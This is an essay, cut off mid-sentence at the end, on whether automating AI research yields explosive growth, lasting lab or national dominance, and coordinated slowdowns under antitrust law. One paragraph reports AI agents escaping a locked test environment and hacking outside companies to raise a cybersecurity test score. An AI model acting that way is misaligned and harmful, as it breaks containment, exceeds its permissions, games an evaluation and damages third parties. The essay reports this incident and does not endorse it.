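*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research at once and projects much faster growth. In its model, progress in one sector, such as software, makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the tendency for ideas to get harder to find.

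Two sectors are enough to see how this works. Suppose that making software one percent better raises the amount it improves each year by 0.6 percent, and that the same is true of chips. Since 0.6 is below 1, percentage growth in either sector would slow down if it were by itself. Now suppose that a one percent improvement in either sector also raises the yearly improvement in the other by 0.5 percent. The combined strength is 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1, so growth in both speeds up. But if better software raised the yearly improvement in chips by only 0.05 percent, the combined strength would be 0.6 + √(0.5 × 0.05), or about 0.76, and growth would slow down again. (In mathematical terms, the combined strength is the largest eigenvalue of a table of these effects.)

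Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI fully automated software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, output became infinite within six years. Real output can't be infinite, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. The scenario requires little automation in other sectors, but full automation of software research is a demanding starting point that no lab has reached. Davidson and colleagues say the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI automates tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti would probably agree, since their own model also produces explosive growth. They differ mostly on how quickly AI will take over tasks outside software.

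Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model has a similar loop, in which spending on chips lets AI do more tasks and the extra output pays for more chips. Its results depend heavily on how much computing power AI needs to take over each further share of human work, which nobody knows for most occupations. Jones and Tonetti say earlier research on explosive growth showed theoretical possibilities, whereas they tried to fit their own model to industry data.

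### How strong is the economic loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues provide a formula that makes it possible to check the investment channel roughly. On their first calibration, the feedback from AI to AI research is at most about 0.56, when self-sustaining acceleration requires 1. Extra output would have to supply the remaining 0.44 by paying for more chips. Suppose that one percent more output buys one percent more new chips, and that compute makes up two-thirds of research costs. If y is the proportional rise in output from one extra point on the ECI, the requirement is

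6.5 × y × (1 + 2/3) > 0.44, so y > 0.04

The 6.5 is the effect of training compute on capability. Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for chips that train models and the 2/3 for chips that do research. (This leaves out any gain from better data.)

Each ECI point would therefore have to raise output by about 4 percent. The index has been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so the whole economy would have to nearly double every year. Even if AI caused all of the usual 2 percent annual growth, each point would raise output by only about a thirtieth of the required amount, so this feedback is currently negligible at the level of the whole economy.

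The case for acceleration looks much stronger for a single AI company. Cunningham and colleagues note that output in the model can also mean one company's revenue. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, or around 7 percent per ECI point, which is above the threshold. Not all of that growth comes from better models, and investors have paid for most of the labs' spending. Still, this means a lab could accelerate for some time without any visible effect on GDP.

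AI spending could not triple every year indefinitely. If it started at 1 percent of GDP, it would exceed the whole of GDP in a little over four years, which Basil Halperin calls "running out of GDP". Local opposition may slow the loop sooner. It led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

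### What companies report

The best direct evidence on the wider economy is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 5,000 executives. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three.

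A 1.4 percent gain over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year, which falls between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. If productivity means output per worker, the two forecasts imply about 0.6 percent fewer workers, or six jobs in a company of 1,000. That is a small change, but it means the executives expected companies to use part of the gain to employ fewer people.

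Executives may not notice small gains, and an average can hide large changes in a few occupations. The survey also came out in early 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI released new models later that year. Still, its results contrast sharply with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported.

GDP also misses some of the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a time. The answers implied that users gain substantially more from the chatbots than the companies earn. Better health could be another large benefit that GDP mostly leaves out. Conversable Economist suggests that if AI helped researchers give people decades more of healthy life, this might matter more than AI's effect on growth.

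### Which jobs would shrink?

Automating part of a job can be good for the people who do it. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Jones points out that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, and they earn more. They do much more than read scans, so help with one task makes the rest of their time more valuable. Jones expects pay to fall where AI can do the entire job, and gives Uber drivers as an example.

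When AI makes a service cheaper, whether employment rises depends on how much more of the service people want. Suppose radiologists spend three-quarters of their time reading scans and AI takes over that part completely. Each radiologist can then handle four times as many patients. If cheaper scans lead doctors to order twice as many, hospitals need half as many radiologists, but if doctors order five times as many, hospitals need a quarter more. Cash machines increased the number of bank tellers for a while, according to Inference Magazine, because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them.

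A narrow acceleration could be hard on workers. If software became free, output would rise by only about 2 percent at a σ of one half, but many people who write software could see their jobs change or disappear. The economy would have little extra income to help them. If AI automated nearly everything, the losses would be far more widespread, but there would also be vastly more output to share.

### Why speed makes the change more costly

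Cunningham and colleagues argue that the costs of economic change probably rise with its speed. When jobs disappear slowly, retirements can absorb the losses. For example, in an occupation with a million workers who each have a 40-year career, about 25,000 retire every year. If AI eliminates 300,000 of the jobs over 15 years, 20,000 disappear each year, and employers can hire fewer new people. If it eliminates them over three years, retirements cover only 75,000 of the lost jobs, and the other 225,000 workers have to find something else to do.

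Displaced workers would also all be looking for jobs at the same time, which would push down pay in whatever occupations they could enter. Retraining would be riskier too, because AI might be able to do the new job before a student finishes a two-year course.

Cunningham and colleagues point to the precedent of the "China shock", the rapid growth of US imports from China, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Many American manufacturing towns lost jobs faster than they gained new ones, and some economists argue that the speed of the change made the harm worse. The comparison is useful because the American economy as a whole kept growing, but that growth did little for towns whose main factory had closed.

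But Chinese imports hit particular industries in particular places, whereas AI affects some of the tasks in a great many occupations, and much of the work it does best is in large cities with plenty of other employers. That might make the losses easier to absorb. But a laid-off factory worker could look for a job in an office or a warehouse without expecting Chinese imports to replace that one next. If AI's abilities kept broadening, a displaced worker's new job might not be safe either. The China shock is decent evidence that speed matters, but we can't use it to estimate how much harm a faster AI transition would do.

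Slow adoption gives workers some protection, but it can also make job losses more sudden. If companies put off using AI for five years while it improves, and competition then forces them all to adopt it at the same time, jobs could disappear much faster than the technology developed.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that laws and public institutions may also lag behind. Some of the harm could arrive before the benefits. In the paper with the same title as his talk, Jones explains that weak links slow the gains from AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can break the chain. A model that excels only at software would add little to GDP, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

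### What would change the forecast

The lower growth estimates would be hard to defend if models improved as quickly at work that is difficult to check, such as managing a project or caring for a patient, as they do at programming. That would suggest that narrow progress was turning into broad progress. Higher scores on coding and mathematics tests would be weaker evidence, since nearly everyone already expects them.

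How quickly machines take over human tasks matters even more. If careful studies found that the rate had risen from 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year to 4 percent across the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario would become the more realistic one. Cheap general-purpose robots would be especially important evidence, because without them most physical work remains a weak link. Rapid automation of office work with hardly any change elsewhere would favour the slow scenario, even if AI research were fully automated.

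AI's share of total spending in the economy could also indicate whether growth will speed up. The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling several-fold a year. If AI's share nevertheless kept rising for many years, AI would be either taking over new tasks or replacing other inputs more easily than computers did, and both would suggest faster growth. If the share levelled off at a few percent, as computing's did, that would be evidence against faster growth.

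Cunningham and colleagues want companies to link records of the tasks their staff use AI for with data on company output. Repeating such a study as models improved would show how much output rises with each gain in capability, which economists currently have to guess. Until then, the executive survey is the easiest study to repeat. If the share of companies reporting no effect fell from nine in ten to five in ten within a couple of years, a very slow transition would look much less likely.

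## When would a lead become lasting economic dominance?

A lead would last if the advantages it brings, such as better research tools, more revenue and more chips, widened it faster than rivals could close it by copying or outspending the leader. In RAND's model of two competing economies, a lead often lasts, mostly because the model usually assumes that a technological lead widens by itself. AI companies have so far found leads hard to keep. OpenAI began 2026 with more than twice Anthropic's revenue but had fallen behind by the summer.

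### A model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leader and a follower, which can be countries or groups of allied countries. In the model, AI can do any work that people can. Sytsma tracks the gaps between the two economies in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely they use it), hardware (how many chips and data centres they have) and other capital. Each gap is a difference in logarithms, so 0 means the two are level and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much.

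The leader starts with a temporary advantage. Once it fades, and as long as chips are plentiful, the gaps change each year roughly as follows:

change in T = aT + bD

change in D = cT − kD

change in H = mY − nH

T, D, H and Y are the gaps between leader and follower in technology, deployment, hardware and income. The follower catches up in deployment at rate k and in hardware at rate n. The other terms are loops that favour the leader: it learns how to improve the technology by using AI widely (b), better technology encourages wider use (c), and a richer economy buys more chips (m).

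The most important number is *a*. A lead in technology shrinks if *a* is negative, as the follower copies the leader's technology, and widens by itself if *a* is positive, because better AI does better AI research.

A lead can grow even if a is negative. With plentiful chips, this happens when

b × c > (−a) × k

Suppose a is −0.2 and k is 0.2. Without the other loops, any gap would halve in about three and a half years. But in one of Sytsma's examples b and c are both 0.9, so the left side is 0.81 and the right side only 0.04. The logarithm of the lead would then double every year until the leader ran short of chips.

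A shortage of chips can stop a lead from growing, because an economy can't use more AI than its hardware can run. If investment responds quickly, the condition for a growing lead becomes b × m > (−a) × (n − m). In another of Sytsma's examples, a is −0.15, n is 0.15, b is 0.2 and m is 0.05. The left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap closes. If the leader reinvested a little more of its extra income in chips, raising m to 0.065, the gap would grow. A chip shortage can therefore help the follower catch up or keep it behind, depending on how quickly the leader can buy more chips.

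### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values for the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| Head start | Runs in which the gap closes | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years, fast investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 to 24% | 39% | 46% |
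| 6 months | 20 to 22% | 45% | 53% |
| 12 months | 20 to 21% | 46% | 57% |
| 24 months | 20 to 22% | 58% | 62% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the gap closes, but it makes an extreme gap more likely. To go from parity to a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percent a year faster than the follower's. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire GDP.

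In the remaining runs the lead keeps growing but doesn't reach a hundredfold. Sytsma counts these as decisive advantages too, although on average the leader is only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. Few people would call that dominance, so the hundredfold runs are the better measure.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive a. Nearly all the rest came from the loop in which income pays for chips and chips improve the technology. Only two came from the loop between use and improvement alone, because growing use soon runs into a shortage of chips. Sytsma shows that extreme dominance is possible without self-reinforcing technology, though it is rare in these simulations.

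### Where the key number comes from

Sytsma drew the parameter *a* evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. In this model, a positive value always produces a growing lead. Positive values make up 62.5 percent of the range, so about that share of the runs was certain to diverge. The reported shares describe how the model behaves across these ranges. They are not probabilities, and Sytsma says they are not forecasts.

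The published counts show how much the results depend on this choice. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive a, and 78 percent of them reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative a, and only 5 or 6 percent of those reached that gap, while more than half converged. Readers can weight these two rates by how likely they think self-reinforcement is.

| Assumed chance that a is positive | Share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
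|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |

Even these figures depend on the other ranges being right, and Sytsma had no data for b and c, which run from 0 to 1.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a short calculation based on Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research. AI software recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of ln(2)/0.5, or 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that full automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can:

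0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

Sytsma rounds this to 0.50. The quarter is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower's software progress became three times as fast, the 3 in brackets would fall to 1 and the result to 0.18.

I think the calculation also has a more basic problem. It gives a fixed amount by which the gap grows each year, whatever the gap's size. But the model multiplies the gap by *a*, so a bigger lead grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with technology 1.3 times as good as the follower's. If the gap, measured as the logarithm of that ratio, grows by a fixed 0.5 a year, the leader's technology is about 190 times as good after ten years. If the gap instead grows at a yearly rate of 0.5 times its current size, the leader's technology is about 80 quadrillion times as good. Either lead would be overwhelming,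 but only the second kind of growth is self-reinforcing, and the calculation doesn't support it.

The lower limit for *a*, −0.30, may understate how quickly followers can copy the leader. At that value, a follower needs 2.3 years to close half of a technology gap. Sytsma bases the limit on how quickly ordinary research and development loses its value, but the best open-weight models have matched closed ones within months. Nobody has measured *a* directly. Under the first calibration of the feedback loop in AI research, *a* would be negative because a lab's lead would shrink even if nobody copied it.

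### Can the follower still stop it?

Sytsma also tested two policies that the follower adopts only once the leader is five times as rich. One, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. The other, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

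| Policy and strength | Hundredfold gaps avoided if technology is self-reinforcing | Hundredfold gaps avoided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Where technology was self-reinforcing and strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by a little over a year on average. This could mean that a self-reinforcing lead is very hard to stop, or that the policy was weak. Strong denial lowers a by only 0.06, and positive values of a run up to 0.50, so a cut of that size would turn only about an eighth of them negative. A policy that actually kept the leader from running its automated research might lower a much more.

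The 93 percent figure is also limited because it comes from only about 80 runs. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion fits the self-reinforcing cases, in which strong denial succeeds about 25 percent of the time if it starts early enough, but it fits the other cases less well, since strengthening a late policy raised its success rate from 30 to 93 percent.

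### From countries to companies

The loops have rough equivalents in business. A lab with better AI gets more customers, whose payments buy chips and whose use produces data. Its researchers also have better agents. However, a company that falls behind has options that a country in the model lacks.

The follower in RAND's model can buy only the hardware its income pays for. A trailing AI company can raise money from investors, as OpenAI did when it spent far more than it earned, or rely on a rich parent company, as Google DeepMind does. It can also pay to use the leader's AI model, unless the leader refuses to sell access. These options make the loop from income to chips much weaker between companies, at least while investors believe the follower can catch up.

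The model also assumes competitive markets and leaves out explicit trade in AI services. It therefore can't be used to determine whether a leading company could raise its prices or drive out rivals, which is most of what dominance means in business. A country could also become dominant without any of its companies doing so. If three American labs stayed level with one another, for example, the United States could pull far ahead of other countries while none of the labs gained much market power.

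Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn in *Concentrating Intelligence* that self-reinforcing AI research could let one lab leave its competitors far behind if further progress doesn't become too difficult.

### When does a better model bring market power?

A lab's profit depends on how much better its model is than the next-best one on sale. Suppose a contract review is worth $100 to a customer if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, and running either model costs $5. The leader's model is right 90 percent of the time and a rival's 80 percent. If the rival charges $5, its customers gain $75 per review on average. The leader can charge at most $15, because at any higher price customers would gain more by using the rival's model.

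The leader makes $10 per review, and customers keep most of the benefit. If the rival catches up, competition pushes the price down to $5 and the profit disappears. If the rival falls back to 60 percent, the leader can charge $35, and it can charge up to $90 if the rival goes out of business. If research speeds up but the lag stays the same, the leader could therefore become more profitable on hard tasks. On easy tasks, which both models get right, it would earn no more than before.

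Price competition was fierce when Korinek and Vipra wrote in November 2024. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92 percent in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs were barely covering the cost of running their models. In blind comparisons, users preferred OpenAI's top model to Google's only about 55 percent of the time, and to the fourth-ranked lab's about 58 percent. GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model a year earlier, but 16 labs had since passed its original version, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

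**Economies of scale**, however, limit how many labs the market can support. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, and the same model can do many kinds of work. Suppose labs together earn $100 billion a year after paying to serve customers, and each must spend $25 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support four labs. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while those earnings only double, it can support two.

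Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell whether training costs or the market would grow faster. They cite an estimate that spending on compute to train frontier systems had roughly tripled each year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. So far, the market seems to have grown fast enough to support more than one leader, though these figures are for revenue, not profit.

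Smaller labs have already had trouble. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the startup $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important part in these takeovers. They also point out that digital platforms lost heavily for years before a few survivors earned monopoly profits, so thin profits now don't rule out a monopoly later.

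**Switching costs** look low for most people. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American user of AI tools uses 2.6 different products. People valued AI tools about equally whichever ones they used, which suggests that the products are close substitutes. Switching costs could rise as AI does longer tasks, because an agent that has spent a year learning a company's procedures would be harder to replace than a chatbot.

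**Data from users** probably helps the leading AI lab less than it helps a search engine. Korinek and Vipra say such data is not the main source of improvement in AI models, and cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that trailing companies can benefit more from data than the leader if each extra piece adds much less than the last. This matters for RAND's model because b partly measures how much a leader learns from having more users. ChatGPT users also gain little when others join, unlike users of a social network.

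A lab could also use its model to gain an advantage in other markets. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. If one lab had a much better model than any other, it could decide which companies succeeded in other industries by choosing who got the model first, and it could favour its own products.

### Who gets the money now?

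At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 39 percent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, had another 30 percent. There are no comparable recent figures for the whole market, but Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI. The table shows run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
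| End of 2025 | $9 billion | about $21 billion | 30% |
| July and August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion | about 60% |
| October and November 2026 | $81 billion | about $70 billion | 54% |

The first two rows come from You and Bye, and the last from Parekh. The comparison is imprecise because the two companies may count revenue differently. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the full price of sales through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, including the share those companies keep. If OpenAI counts only its own share, and the cloud companies keep 14 percent of Anthropic's total, the two companies' revenues would be equal. But the earlier reversal is too large for accounting to explain easily. OpenAI's lead in revenue and users did not keep Anthropic from catching up.

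#### Suppliers

Suppliers take a large part of what the labs earn. According to figures from Sacra, a research firm, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 cents in the second. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Its operating loss over the first nine months of the year was $1.26 billion. A company with no close rivals and plenty of chips would probably have done much better, though Anthropic could also have earned more by spending less on research.

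Chip makers have had fewer competitors than the labs. According to one estimate from early 2024, Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main kind used for AI. Google has its own chips, which give it some protection from a dominant supplier, and Amazon and Microsoft have been designing their own too. A lab without its own chips has to bargain with companies that may also sell competing models.

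Long contracts give a lab a reliable supply but also tie it to its suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, about 11 times its annual revenue run rate, with half due by the end of 2030. According to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026), the company warned in its own filing that growth may slow sharply.

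Some suppliers also gain as shareholders. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is more than Anthropic's revenue for the year to September, about $35 billion. So even if Anthropic became dominant, part of the gain would go to companies that already have a lot of market power.

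#### Customers

Business customers have some bargaining power because a fairly small number of them can provide most of a lab's revenue. About 11,900 customers provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, an average of $2.2 million each. Some were already questioning the cost by June, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40 percent reported that AI had reduced their costs by less than 10 percent. Even a lab with no competitors can't charge customers much more than they think its model is worth.

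The experiments on giving up AI chatbots suggest that individual users keep most of the value. From the answers of about 2,000 American users in March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the average user would want $124.50 to go without AI tools for a month. Over a year, that comes to

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 = $172 billion

Consumers worldwide paid the leading AI companies an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025, so the companies received at most about 8 percent of the combined value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by William Nordhaus that found innovators captured only about 3 percent of the total benefit from major technologies in the late twentieth century. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the American estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but value per user had fallen slightly.

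A minority of users accounts for most of this value. The median user would accept $11.48 a month, and if every user gave that answer, the total would be only about $16 billion. The answers are also hypothetical, and people often want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it.

The study leaves out business customers, who provide much of the labs' revenue, so we can't use it to work out how the gains from AI as a whole are divided. It also measures the value of having any AI tool. The value of having the best one instead of the second-best is probably much smaller, which is why users keep so much of the value while the labs compete. A monopolist could take more of that value, for example by charging heavy users much higher prices. About 12 percent of respondents refused to give up AI tools even for $500 a month, the highest amount in the survey.

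### Could one company become too powerful?

If AI could do nearly all work, the market for AI models would be almost the whole economy. Korinek and Vipra warn that a company controlling that market would have political and social power far beyond its industry. Fist and colleagues give historical examples of harm done by powerful companies. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch East India Company gained a monopoly on nutmeg by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the people of the Banda Islands. In the 1950s, the United Fruit Company used lobbying and public relations to help bring about a coup in Guatemala.

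Governments may be able to stop a lab from turning its lead into lasting dominance, because states are much stronger than companies. They can tax a lab, break it up or take control of its data centres, which are large and easy to find. In June 2026 Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, took two models offline to comply with export controls.

The historical cases weaken this reply, because both companies had help from governments. The Dutch state had given the East India Company the right to wage war, and United Fruit used the US government to get what it wanted. A government that needs a lab's models for defence might likewise support the lab instead of regulating it. A government could also take control of the lab and use its models against political opponents, which would be a worse problem than private power.

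Rivals are a good check on a leading lab while they are close behind it, since customers and governments can switch to them. Chip makers and cloud companies could also refuse to serve a lab that abused its position. But a company that owns shares in the lab, or expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from its contracts, has a strong reason to keep serving it. Other countries' governments may have less influence over the lab than its own government does, especially if their companies depend on its model and have no good substitute.

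These checks would be weakest if technology became strongly self-reinforcing, because rivals would fall behind and governments would have less time to act. The danger might also come before any hundredfold gap in income, because an AI model much better than others at hacking or persuasion could give its owner political influence while the company was still a small part of the economy. Sytsma's economic model can't be used to assess that risk, since it covers only economic strength and not how the leader would use it.

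I find a lasting private monopoly hard to reconcile with the late-2026 market, in which two labs had similar revenue and suppliers took more than half of what one of them earned. This evidence is less reassuring about a lab that has fully automated its research, because no such lab has existed yet. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading labs' best tools and requiring labs to share some research results. Both would make it harder for one company to stay ahead, but they could also spread dangerous abilities.

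## Can competing labs agree to slow down?

By early December 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for limits on how fast frontier AI advances, but the labs had not agreed on any. A lab that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. An agreement would solve that problem only if each lab could check what the others were doing, and the technology for checking is still immature. American labs must also comply with antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors.

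### Why each lab keeps racing

Suppose two labs decide every month whether to race or slow down. The table shows what the month is worth to each lab, counting both its profit and the danger of moving too fast. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 6 each | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| Lab A races | A gets 8, B gets 1 | 3 each |

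If lab B slows down, lab A gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the labs in July.

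Restraint is easier when the same labs face each other month after month. Suppose two labs both slow down, and each threatens to return to full speed permanently if it catches the other cheating. A cheater gains 2 points a month until its rival finds out, then loses 3 points a month until the race ends. On average, a lab gains nothing by cheating if there is at least a 40 percent chance that the race will still be going when its rival finds out. If the race has a 5 percent chance of ending in any given month, the rival can take nearly 18 months to notice before cheating becomes worthwhile. If the chance is 20 percent, the rival has only about four months. Faster AI progress could therefore make an agreement harder to keep, because a cheater might win before its rival noticed.

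Inspectors could shorten the delay and make fines possible. If they caught half of all cheating, a fine of more than 4 per month of cheating would cancel the gain of 2.

A large lead can make slowing down easier or harder. A lab that is far ahead may be able to slow down alone for a while without losing customers. But if it would get 7 a month even when both labs race, it has no reason to accept 6 for joint restraint. A lead gained by cheating also weakens the rival's threat to resume racing. If the cheater would still get 6 a month after the rival did so, it would lose nothing by being caught.

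### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how a race affects the effort labs put into safety. Each lab has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The lab with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A lab values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

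Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and e is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4. At that level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4). If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would do better by reducing its own safety enough to overtake it.

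With e at 0.5 and skill spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of labs | No lab knows any lab's skill, even its own | Each lab knows only its own skill | Every lab knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely in all three cases as the number of labs grows. It is also more likely when labs know how capable they are, because a lab that knows it is weak cuts safety to stay competitive, and stronger labs then cut theirs in response. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger rises the more labs know about their own and one another's abilities. In this example, however, full knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge, because a lab that can see it is well ahead can take more care without losing its lead.

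The percentages depend on made-up inputs, and the labs in the model choose only once and can't make deals. The model is therefore a reason to worry about labs publishing their progress, but it can't be used to judge the effect of sharing information that would help them enforce an agreement.

### Calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company argued that a single lab could stop immediately, but that this would mostly change which lab was in front. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

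On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives, and by early August there were over 1,300 signatories. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

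Dario Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company was in the lead. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on the ECI. A lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep racing until the others do, as the payoff table would predict.

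On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

Eleven days later, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None of these limits how fast a lab may develop its models. The political reporter Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

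### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A deal to delay better models looks a lot like a deal to restrict output, which the law is meant to prevent. A safety motive may not make the deal legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court left it to Congress to decide when competition is too dangerous.

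The subscribers, however, need evidence of an actual agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a complaint can't rest only on companies behaving similarly, and executives may praise one another's essays without having agreed to anything.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, because the legal risk depends on what the labs discuss or agree to. Labs can probably share security warnings or testing methods fairly safely, and companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law. A promise not to train models above a certain level is much riskier. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

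A slowdown could make the labs richer, which is a good reason to be wary of an exemption. In the earlier example, a model earns $10 billion a year and costs $3 billion to develop. The lab loses money if rivals replace the model after three months. If they replace it after a year, the lab gains about $6 billion after allowing for interest at 10 percent. Customers would lose out because models would improve more slowly.

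A limit set by law would avoid this problem, because the labs wouldn't have to agree with each other. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for such a law in November. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include outside evaluators who would work inside the labs with much the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

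### A cap on how well models predict text

Any limit needs a measure. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

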